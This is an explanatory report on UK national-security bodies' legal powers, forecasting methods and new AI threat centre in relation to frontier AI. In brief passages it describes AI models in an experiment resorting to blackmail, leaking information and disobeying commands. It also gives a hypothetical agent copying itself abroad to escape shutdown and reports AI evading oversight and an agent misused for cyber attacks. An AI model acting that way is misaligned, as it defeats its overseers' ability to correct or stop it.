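# What the UK's national-security bodies do about frontier AI besides regulation

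## The bodies involved and the powers they have

The United Kingdom's national-security bodies are its three intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ), the intelligence arm of the Ministry of Defence, and the committees and officials at the centre of government who turn intelligence into assessments and decisions. They collect intelligence on how hostile states and terrorists use advanced AI, help companies and public services defend their networks, lend staff and expertise to the government's AI testers, and support ministers in talks with other governments. None of them regulates AI, and the UK has no general AI law for them to enforce.

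During 2026 ministers began to ask more of these bodies. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), warned of serious incidents in which AI systems "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He said the government could not rely on the companies alone to assess and manage such risks.

### Five terms, and a distinction from weapons

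Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry without separate training for each job. One example is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which government scientists were testing in October 2026.

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), agents "can perform complex tasks with little human supervision". If someone asks about a broken web page, a chatbot gives an explanation, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again until the page works.

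Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as a fraudster who fakes a relative's voice to get money out of a pensioner. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. As an example of misalignment, the House of Lords Library cited an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in its briefing for a January 2026 debate. The researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a made-up company and then put them under pressure. Some of the models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

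Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, an agent told to keep a company's website running no matter what might copy itself to rented servers abroad, so that switching off the original no longer stops it. Misalignment can cause a loss of control, but staff who notice a misaligned system and shut it down within a minute have not lost control of it. The House of Lords Library, following the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, also described a passive route, in which the system does nothing to escape but people stop supervising it properly because its decisions come too fast, they trust it too much, or their competitors have already automated the same work.

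The difference between misuse and loss of control usually matters a good deal to an intelligence agency. Misuse involves a person with a motive, whom investigators can look for, deter or prosecute, whereas a misaligned agent may have only an owner who did not intend the harm. The two categories can overlap, since a person can deliberately build a system that resists being switched off.

People also use the word "autonomous" for a separate subject, military drones and other weapons that select targets without a human decision each time. A government has decided in advance that such a weapon should act alone, has set its limits, and has put a commander in charge who answers for the result. If the weapon does what the commander wanted, nobody has lost control of it, even if there are good reasons to object to it. When an agent escapes oversight, nobody in authority has approved what it is doing,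 and it may have no connection to weapons at all, as with an office assistant that has been given a password. The categories can overlap, for example when a drone ignores an order to return. Self-directing malware that a hostile state releases on purpose belongs with the weapons, though to the victim it may look just like a runaway agent. Parliament has held a separate inquiry into weapons, and the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published its report, *Proceed with caution*, in December 2023.

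### What each body does

MI5, officially the Security Service, works mainly inside the UK. Its function under the *Security Service Act 1989* is "the protection of national security", in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of agents of foreign powers, and attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. It also protects the country's economic well-being against threats from people abroad. Since 1996 its functions have also included supporting the police and other law enforcement agencies against serious crime. In October 2026 the government announced that MI5 would house a new AI Threat Assessment Centre to serve every department.

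MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers secret intelligence overseas. Its functions under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* are "to obtain and provide information" about "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands", and "to perform other tasks" relating to those actions or intentions. The second phrase is broad enough to cover covert operations. MI6 may carry out these functions only for national security, for the country's economic well-being, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. Its remit clearly covers a foreign army's secret project to automate cyber attacks, but would not ordinarily cover a London start-up's new model.

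The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) has two functions under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* that are in tension. The first is to "monitor, make use of or interfere with" electromagnetic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them. Today this covers phones, networks and computers, and "interfere" includes hacking as well as listening. The second is to give advice and assistance on "cryptography and other matters relating to the protection of information". GCHQ can offer this to the armed forces, the government and, where it sees fit, "to other organisations or persons, or to the general public".

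The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, does most of this protective work. It publishes guidance on cyber defence and helps organisations deal with serious attacks. It has no statute of its own, so its legal basis is GCHQ's advice function in the 1994 Act. The Act limits GCHQ's monitoring and interference to slightly narrower versions of MI6's three permitted purposes, but it does not limit GCHQ's advice in this way. The NCSC can therefore help a hospital or an AI company secure its systems without first showing that national security is at stake.

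Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, studies foreign armed forces and their weapons, increasingly including the AI in them. The Joint Intelligence Committee brings together the heads of the agencies and other senior officials, who agree on a common assessment of a threat and send it to ministers. The committee does not collect intelligence itself. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers under the Prime Minister, decides how to respond to these threats. All three bodies operate under ministers' ordinary authority to organise the government's work, and no Act sets out their functions.

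| Body | Main function | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 | Protects national security, mainly at home | *Security Service Act 1989*, section 1 |
| MI6 | Gathers intelligence and carries out other tasks abroad | *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, section 1 |
| GCHQ | Intercepts and interferes with communications and equipment | *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, section 3(1)(a) |
| NCSC | Advises on cyber defence and helps with serious attacks | *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, section 3(1)(b), as part of GCHQ |
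| Defence Intelligence | Studies foreign military forces and weapons | None of its own; part of the Ministry of Defence |
| Joint Intelligence Committee | Agrees assessments for ministers | None; a committee of officials |
| National Security Council | Decides national-security policy | None; a committee of ministers |

Both Acts place the agencies "under the authority of the Secretary of State", a title that several senior ministers hold at once, so a Prime Minister can change which minister answers for which agency without Parliament's approval. By tradition the Home Secretary has answered for MI5, and the Foreign Secretary for MI6 and for GCHQ, including the NCSC. Defence Intelligence comes under the Defence Secretary. The Joint Intelligence Committee and the National Security Council serve the Prime Minister. GCHQ's director must report every year to both the Prime Minister and the Secretary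 of State.

AI policy spans the responsibilities of all these bodies. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said that the Prime Minister had given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. But the government had a separate cyber minister, and the Security Minister was to present its National Cyber Action Plan. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting directly to the Prime Minister, was leading the wider programme. An AI incident that begins in a company's software and ends in a power cut could plausibly involve several of these ministers and the Taskforce at once.

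The functions in the two Acts describe what each agency is for, but an agency generally also needs a warrant to hack a device or intercept a call. GCHQ's director must ensure that the agency obtains information only as far as its functions require, and discloses it only as far as its functions or criminal proceedings require. Much of the wording concerns "persons" and their intentions, so it is unclear whether it covers an AI system acting without human direction.

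### Regulation, and how much of it the UK has

A state normally regulates an industry by setting binding rules, requiring licences for the riskier activities, sending inspectors, and punishing those who break the rules. These parts depend on each other. Narayan gives the example of cotton mills, where Parliament's laws to protect child workers achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

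The national-security bodies do not have a regulator's powers over AI companies. An AI company does not need a licence to release a model in the UK, as a drug company does to sell a medicine. Even if it did, the functions of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ would not let them grant or refuse one. They also cannot fine a developer for careless testing. The NCSC can advise a company on how to protect its model files from theft, but the company can ignore the advice.

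No other British body can license or ban a frontier model either. The House of Lords Library reported in January 2026 that the UK had no AI-specific legislation. Existing regulators apply existing law to uses of AI in fields such as medicine and finance, guided by non-statutory principles from a 2023 white paper. Some particular uses are prohibited, and Narayan took credit for a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Such a ban applies to the person who makes the image and doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

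Labour, now the governing party, promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech. In March 2025 a minister was still refining the proposals and expected to consult on them "in due course". By June the *Guardian* was reporting that ministers had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the science and technology secretary, told MPs that she was considering action in specific areas rather than one all-encompassing bill.

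Pressure for new powers returned in the autumn of 2026. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. In the same week, members of the House of Lords were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). A month later, the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

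On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the cyber security of essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and of some of the digital firms that serve them. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the stated aim was to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow.

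Critics thought the clause went much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. If an energy company relies on a model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and so come within the bill. Smith objected to the breadth of the power and to its late introduction, which left perhaps a single day for scrutiny.

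Smith was writing as an opponent, and the clause's reach in practice will depend on secondary legislation. But if Smith's reading is roughly right, this is the closest the UK has come to regulating frontier developers. It still would not be a licensing system, because releasing a model would not in itself trigger the duties, which would depend on who uses it. Smith describes the new powers as belonging to the government, and there is no sign that MI5 or MI6 would exercise them. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported on 16 November that a major vote on the bill was eight days away and that a House of Lords committee thought the bill too weak on security standards.

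### What the bodies can do without regulating

Most of the remaining work starts with assessment. Analysts combine secret intelligence with public and technical information to judge how likely a threat is and how bad it would be. Nobody has to act on the result, so its value depends on whether ministers read and believe it. An agency can also make its judgement public. In his annual speech on threats in October 2025, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, raised future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems", but stressed that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". Such a warning can reach company boards over which MI5 has no authority.

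Advice is more specific and comes mostly from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The AI Security Institute, a government research body outside the intelligence agencies, does most of the testing. It examines leading models before and after release and briefs policymakers on its findings.

The agencies have powers to investigate and disrupt threats that few regulators can match. MI5 can investigate a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, and can help the police build a case. With the right warrant, GCHQ can break into a foreign hacking group's servers and disable them. The agencies use these severe measures against adversaries. The measures are poorly suited to a law-abiding company that is careless with a powerful model, even though some of the worst AI incidents could start at such a company.

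The NCSC has long responded to cyber attacks by finding out what went wrong, containing the attack and helping the people affected. In October 2026 the government was only taking what Narayan called "the first steps" towards doing the same for harm caused by AI agents, with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute both involved in the planning. The Cabinet Office expected that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

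The government relies partly on negotiation to get what a regulator could demand. In the autumn of 2026 it wanted the AI Security Institute to keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Narayan described weeks of work with the companies and the US government, including a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York. The talks succeeded, and testing of the newest models went ahead. But the access depends on goodwill and could be withdrawn, and companies' compliance with what ministers ask them to do with the results depends on goodwill too. In the Cabinet Office announcement of 12 October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but no British authority had the power to order this.

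## Horizon scanning: how the agencies look for future AI threats

Horizon scanning is the organised search for threats that do not exist yet or are only beginning to emerge. It gives agencies time to prepare, since recruiting specialists or writing an emergency plan can take a year or more. An agency that waits for the first serious attack has to do both while responding to it.

Scanning differs from forecasting, which estimates the probability of a defined event by a defined date, and from present-threat assessment, which explains what an adversary is doing now. For malware that uses an AI model to rewrite itself whenever security software catches it, a scanner asks whether it could matter in five years and what would have to happen first. A forecaster estimates how likely criminals are to use it against a British power company by the end of 2028. An analyst of present threats examines a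 hospital's infected server to find out who wrote the code on it.

Defence Intelligence distinguishes insight, which explains something that has happened, from foresight, which predicts what might happen next. Scanning and forecasting are both foresight. A single document often mixes them with assessment of the present. For example, one paragraph in an NCSC paper on AI can cover both what criminals already do and what they may do by 2027.

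### From weak signals to a minister

*The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the government's guide to the skills its analysts need, requires them to understand what decision a minister or official faces before they gather any information. This rule is hard to apply to horizon scanning. A minister is unlikely to commission a paper on a threat that nobody has noticed, so somebody in the agencies has to raise the question without being asked.

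Analysts then collect weak signals, small pieces of evidence that mean little alone. A signal might be an academic paper on automated hacking, a new product on a criminal forum, or a foreign ministry's odd order for computer chips. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. Secret sources help less with AI than with a submarine programme, for example. *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (Omand, 2010) advises analysts to keep judgements about "mysteries" separate from those about "secrets". A secret is something that someone knows but hides, such as the number of missiles in a silo. How capable next year's AI models will be is mostly a mystery, because even their developers do not know, so no agent or intercept can reveal it.

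The next step is to build scenarios, which are short accounts of how things could turn out. Scenarios make planners think through futures they would otherwise skip, without assigning probabilities to them. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, did this in October 2023 in *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper describes five versions of 2030, including one in which AI disappoints its backers. Its account of the technology is out of date, because it was written when the leading systems were chatbots, but its open questions have dated less. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library was still citing it on how little was known about loss of control, including how fast the relevant capabilities would advance and whether AI systems would ever use them.

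Analysts also need indicators, which are observable events that suggest which scenario is coming true. *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* (Jones, 2026) recalls a famously poor one. In the early 1980s, KGB officers in London had to count the lights still on late in the evening at the Ministry of Defence, on the theory that more lights meant a strike on the Soviet Union was more likely. Officials work late for many reasons, so the count was almost no help in predicting a strike. A useful indicator appears when the threat is real, seldom appears otherwise, and appears early enough to act on.

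The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, says that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a weak indicator because attacks also increase when a war starts or a criminal gang recruits, and by the time the increase shows in the figures, the victims have already been harmed.

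The analyst then writes a judgement and attaches a probability. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets the standards for this. Analysts should separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and should understand how the assessment would change if an assumption proved wrong. In 2024, for example, the NCSC stated its assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI (AI advanced enough to transform society) over the following two years, and said officials should keep that assumption under review.

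Finally, the judgement goes to ministers, either through the Joint Intelligence Committee or directly from the agency that wrote it. Some judgements are also published. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, presented the NCSC's 2025 report at the agency's annual conference with the words "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment". Publication matters because those who have to act on a cyber judgement are mostly company directors, who will never see a secret paper. The science department has had a Central AI Risk Function since autumn 2023, which works with the AI Security Institute to coordinate efforts to make AI risks less likely and less harmful.

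### The probability yardstick

PHIA is both a post and a small team, which the government set up in 2005 within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the staff who support assessment at the centre of government. The holder heads a profession of more than 1,700 intelligence analysts. The team maintains the probability yardstick, which gives each of a few common phrases a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
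|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95 to just under 100% |

According to PHIA's guidance, *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, the scale is meant to help readers understand a judgement and to stop analysts from writing sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but commit nobody to anything. PHIA's team used academic research to choose terms and ranges that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

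The match is imperfect. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) warned that the language of uncertainty can confuse people. The British scale has also changed. On the version that Omand presented in 2010, "unlikely" meant 15 to 20% and "realistic possibility" meant 25 to 50%. An official who knows only the older scale would take today's "unlikely" to mean a considerably lower probability than intended.

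In its best-known AI judgement, from May 2025, the NCSC said the arrival of "fully automated, end-to-end" versions of advanced attacks was "unlikely to 2027". Such an attack would run from the first search for a weakness to the final theft or damage without a skilled person guiding it. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between about one in four and one in three, which is too high for a power station, for example, to ignore. A company director who took the judgement to mean "this will not happen before 2027" would be badly misreading it, though that is a natural reading in ordinary English.

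The sentence is also ambiguous, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the NCSC did not define "advanced". PHIA's standards call for a way to state confidence as well as probability, so that readers can tell a 30% based on good evidence from a 30% that is close to a guess. The published assessments of 2024 and 2025 have probability terms throughout but no confidence ratings.

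### MI5's warning about autonomous AI

In his speech of 16 October 2025, McCallum disclaimed "Hollywood movie scenarios" but said that MI5 needed to "scope out the next frontier", meaning autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He presented this as a more distant concern alongside the threats MI5 already faced, and did not give a percentage for its likelihood.

Most of the passage is cautious. McCallum said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering, and called himself, on the whole, a tech optimist. He said AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to cause harm. He said the public would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about what defending the country might require in the years ahead, and that this work was under way.

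The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) opened by reporting that British spies had begun work on "rogue" AI, a word that does not appear in the passage. McCallum was probably right to give no probability or date. An agency that has only begun to scope out a problem has little basis for choosing between "remote chance" and "realistic possibility", and a number from the head of MI5 would have made headlines for years. Without a probability or date, however, nobody can later check whether the warning was well judged. A year later the government announced the assessment centre in MI5, so the speech was at least an early sign of where the agency was heading.

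### The National Risk Register

A possible AI threat normally enters national emergency planning through the classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register. An older paper on the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists two criteria for including a scenario. It must meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security. There must also be a credible possibility that it will occur within two years, which generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year.

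The probability test is very easy to pass. The yardstick's lowest band, "remote chance", extends to about 5%, which is 5,000 times the threshold, so someone who thinks a serious loss of control very improbable could still put it on the list. Evidence is harder to provide, because officials can estimate the chance of a flood from centuries of records but have no comparable record of AI systems escaping oversight. A two-year window also excludes dangers that most experts expect later, even if preparing for them would take longer than two years.

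The 2023 National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow and continuous one, and gave it no emergency scenario of its own. It did include scenarios for cyber attacks on infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid therefore fits an existing plan fairly well, since engineers have to restore power whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. The existing plans are much less suited to an AI agent that spreads between companies' servers with no attacker behind it.

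### What the NCSC expected, and what happened

The NCSC has published three AI assessments in under three years. They are the best public record of how well British horizon scanning on AI has worked.

The assessment of January 2024 looked two years ahead. Analysts divided attackers into three groups by skill and rated how much AI would help each group at five stages of an attack. They expected the largest gains in social engineering, such as phishing emails that trick people into handing over passwords. Novices would gain most, from a low base. Analysts expected AI to give minimal or no help with lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one machine to others on the same network. More advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" and would need good training data, expertise and money. An official described the use of AI in attacks as "evolutionary not revolutionary" in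 the NCSC's press release, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*.

By May 2025 the emphasis had moved from deceiving people to attacking software. The NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI that helps to find flaws in code and write programs to exploit them. The time between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so a divide would almost certainly open between well-defended systems and a large number of weaker ones. Skilled people would stay "in the loop" of advanced attacks while they experimented with automating parts of them. The NCSC also warned that "Technical surprise is likely", which means a probability of 55 to 75% on the scale it uses.

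Most of these predictions have held up. The 2024 forecast about phishing and novices got the direction right, and in 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for reconnaissance, social engineering and basic malware. The evidence is largely the NCSC's assessment of its own forecasts, though nothing public contradicts it.

The 2025 judgement about software flaws has proved even more accurate. According to The Record's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Burrows (2026), in *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical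 infrastructure*, reported that a week before Horne spoke, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites.

The NCSC's May 2025 judgement that full automation was unlikely is closer to being wrong. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. People still chose the targets, so the NCSC's judgement held, but the report came only six months after it was published. The NCSC had also expected that only highly capable states with good training data and heavy investment would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, yet a capable state got much of that benefit from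 a commercial model. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* described AI agents as making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. The NCSC's judgement was defensible when it was made, but anyone still planning around it at the end of 2026 is relying on an outdated estimate.

Taken alone, however, the incident figures that the NCSC chose as its indicator in 2024 suggest that attackers have made little use of AI. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) states that in the year to August 2026 the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, down from 204 the previous year. The fall could reflect better defences, a change in how staff classify cases, or chance, so the count was a poor indicator of the threat from AI.

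### The outlook to 2028

In autumn 2026 the agency published its third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers current trends and the outlook to 2028. The NCSC gave its main judgements for the same period in its Annual Review on 3 November:

- It is "highly likely", meaning a probability of 80 to 90%, that by 2028 attackers will have hit critical national infrastructure with ransomware that relies on AI-powered malware. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.
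- It is also highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals by then.
- China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and highly likely has the intent to do so.
- AI is more likely to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find entirely new vulnerabilities.
- Defenders will keep a structural advantage, because they own the systems and can monitor and change them, but only if they invest in using it.

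Horne had made a related judgement in a June lecture hosted by RUSI, a defence think tank. According to RUSI's summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he said attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The ransomware judgement concerns a different event, so its use of "highly likely" does not mean that the NCSC had raised its estimate.

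The ransomware judgement is bolder than anything in the two earlier assessments, but how bold depends on what "AI-powered malware" means. If it includes any malicious program that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, the event may already have happened, since the NCSC thought in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly using AI for basic malware. An 80 to 90% chance within about two years is a striking claim if the malware has to query a model while it runs and adapt to what it finds.

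Good evidence supports the expectation that old techniques will dominate. Constantin reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. The judgement about new vulnerabilities looks less secure, given what AI had helped researchers find the week before. Attackers may have little reason to look for new flaws while so many old ones remain open, but that could change quickly if defenders patch the old ones.

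### Whether the outlooks can keep up

The second assessment came about sixteen months after the first, and the third about a year and a half after that. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert on how AI would change cyber attack and defence, warning, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

About a month after the newest outlook, the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026). Haigh wrote that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changed the calculation of risk for all organisations. Quick posts like this are a sensible way to cover the gap between assessments. But if a step change in December also alters the odds that the NCSC gave for 2028, the agency needs to publish revised odds so that ministers and company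 boards don't keep planning with figures its own staff no longer believe.

There is a reasonable case for the slower documents, because much of what they cover does not change within months. A water company may keep its control equipment for decades, and China's interest in British infrastructure does not depend on the latest AI model. A two-year outlook suits decisions about budgets and replacement programmes, but it is much less suitable for judging what AI can do. The NCSC's assessments combine slow-changing and fast-changing judgements in one document with a single date.

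One remedy would be to revise judgements in response to events instead of on a schedule. The NCSC came close to this in 2024 when it said its assumption about breakthroughs needed review, but it did not say what would trigger that review. It could name a test result in advance, such as an AI agent breaking into a realistic test network and reaching its target without human help, and commit to revising its judgements within weeks of seeing it. Test results would also be better indicators than incident counts, because they can arrive before anyone is harmed.

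Jones's speech is relevant to the problem mainly because it is modest about prediction. "We cannot predict the future, but we can provide foresight to reduce uncertainty," he told the seminar, describing Defence Intelligence's role as finding "the signal in the noise". The speech also shows how easily officials can depart from the yardstick, because Jones's list of threats included "the exponential rise in AI driven offensive cyber-attacks". Less than three weeks earlier, The Record had reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the flood of newly discovered flaws. The situation may have changed in those weeks, or Defence Intelligence may have been looking at different attacks. A minister who heard both statements would have had trouble telling which explanation was right, because Jones gave no range, date or baseline for the "exponential" rise.

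### What false alarms cost

Even a good warning system produces many false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 5% chance of gaining a dangerous new AI capability in any quarter. An indicator goes off in 90% of the quarters when they gain one and 20% of the quarters when they don't. In 1,000 quarters, attackers would gain a capability in 50, and the indicator would go off in 45 of those. It would also go off in 190 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 235 alarms, or 19%, would be real.

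Each false alarm takes money and skilled staff away from other work, and few people understand both AI and intelligence work. False alarms also damage the agencies' credibility, which is especially serious because the agencies depend on directors believing them. A director who has spent heavily on one threat that never came will be slower to pay for the next. McCallum therefore has good reason to be careful about hype.

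Missed warnings can cost far more. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a cyber attack in 2025. If a company has a 25% chance of a loss that size, which is at the bottom of the "unlikely" band, its expected loss is £49 million. A £10 million programme that halved the risk would save £24.5 million on average, so it would be worth buying even though the attack probably wouldn't happen. An agency that warned only about likely events would not warn that company.

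False alarms are also hard to identify afterwards. If infrastructure companies respond to the November warning by fixing their old systems, and no AI-powered ransomware gets through by 2028, the NCSC's "highly likely" will look like a mistake, even though the warning may be why none got through.

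## MI5's assessment centre and the misuse of AI by terrorists and states

In his annual threat speech on 13 October 2026, McCallum announced that MI5 would house a new AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). Constantin (2026) reports in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that the centre's experts come from the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which leads the work against organised crime. They will write assessments that draw on both secret and public information. Khanna (2026) reports in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* that McCallum said these would "separate the bluster from the realities".

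When journalists asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth". Constantin said that without it, departments might offer competing views. For example, if a minister asks whether a new model could help a terrorist, scientists at the AI Security Institute can say what the model did in tests, while MI5's investigators can say what suspects have tried to do with older ones. Both answers may be right and still leave the minister unsure how worried to be.

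By early December 2026 the government had not published AITAC's size, its budget or any of its assessments. It is also unclear whether AITAC will publish anything, or whether it will take over the AI forecasts that the NCSC now writes. The centre is hard to judge without these details. The announcement is consistent with a staff of a dozen analysts, who could do little more than edit other bodies' papers, or of a hundred, who could commission their own research.

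The three named contributors are also an odd match for biological weapons, the threat McCallum ranks highest. The government's main expertise on those weapons is at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, part of the Ministry of Defence, and in the UK Health Security Agency. Both may well be involved, since Khanna described the centre as drawing on "a range of bodies".

The list also omits companies. American commentators have been debating a similar institution, and War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, described a think tank's proposal for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". The American proposals are all meant to strengthen channels between government and industry, because developers are usually the first to learn what their models can do and who is abusing them. AITAC will presumably get much of this information from the AI Security Institute,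 which already works with the developers.

### The two older centres

AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) opened in June 2003 and brought together staff from sixteen departments and agencies, including the police. Its analysts work together at MI5's headquarters and can draw on their home organisations' knowledge. JTAC's head answers to MI5's director general, but JTAC sets the national terrorism threat level without seeking ministers' approval.

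The threat level is JTAC's best-known product. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), a page from the police's counter-terrorism advice service, lists five levels, from "low" to "critical". In May 2026 the level was "severe", meaning an attack is "highly likely". Analysts set the level by considering the available intelligence, what terrorists can do, what they intend and how soon they might act. The police and the owners of crowded places then adjust their security to the level. It gives no date, so nobody can score it as they could a forecast.

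JTAC made a well-known misjudgement in late May 2005, when it lowered the threat level after concluding that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack the UK. Six weeks later, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. JTAC had a good method and experienced staff, but it did not know about the plot. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later accepted that the decision was not unreasonable given the intelligence available.

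MI5's centre for state threats began in 2017 as the Joint State Threats Assessment Team. It covers espionage, assassination, sabotage and interference in democracy by foreign governments. It does not issue a public threat level. Its analysts deal with a few intelligence services that MI5 has followed for decades, so they generally know who the adversary is and argue about what it will do next.

| Centre | Started | What analysts judge | What they can learn from |
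|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre | 2003 | Terrorists' intentions, abilities and timing | Past attacks, failed plots and known groups |
| Centre for state threats | 2017 | Hostile acts by foreign governments | Long experience of a few intelligence services |
| AI Threat Assessment Centre | 2026 | What AI adds to threats, and AI as a risk in itself | A small number of cases, and test results that date quickly |

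AITAC can copy much from these centres. Seconded staff bring contacts and access that a new body could not build quickly, and a common method lets a police officer and a computer scientist debate the same judgement. Independence from ministers matters at least as much for AI as for terrorism, because the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain and could find a pessimistic assessment inconvenient.

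The approach to capability works less well for AI. A terrorist group's skills usually change slowly, as members train, buy equipment and make mistakes, and analysts can follow this through informants and intercepted messages. An AI company can change the capability of every group in the world within a day by releasing a model, which makes part of the existing assessment out of date even though the groups' intentions haven't changed. To keep its assessments current, AITAC needs test results at about the time of a model's public release, or earlier.

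A single national threat level for AI would be a mistake. JTAC's threat level measures only how likely an attack is. A level for AI would have to average the risk of faked videos with that of a man-made epidemic, so a police chief who saw it rise would not know what to do. Separate judgements for each type of actor and harm would be harder to remember but much more useful.

### One agreed view, and the lesson of Iraq

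The case for giving ministers a single assessment is strong. Ministers are busy, and when two assessments conflict they can choose the one that suits a policy they already hold. In a fast-moving incident there may be no time to reconcile papers from several departments. Such conflicts arose in late 2026, when official and expert statements disagreed about whether AI-driven attacks had risen.

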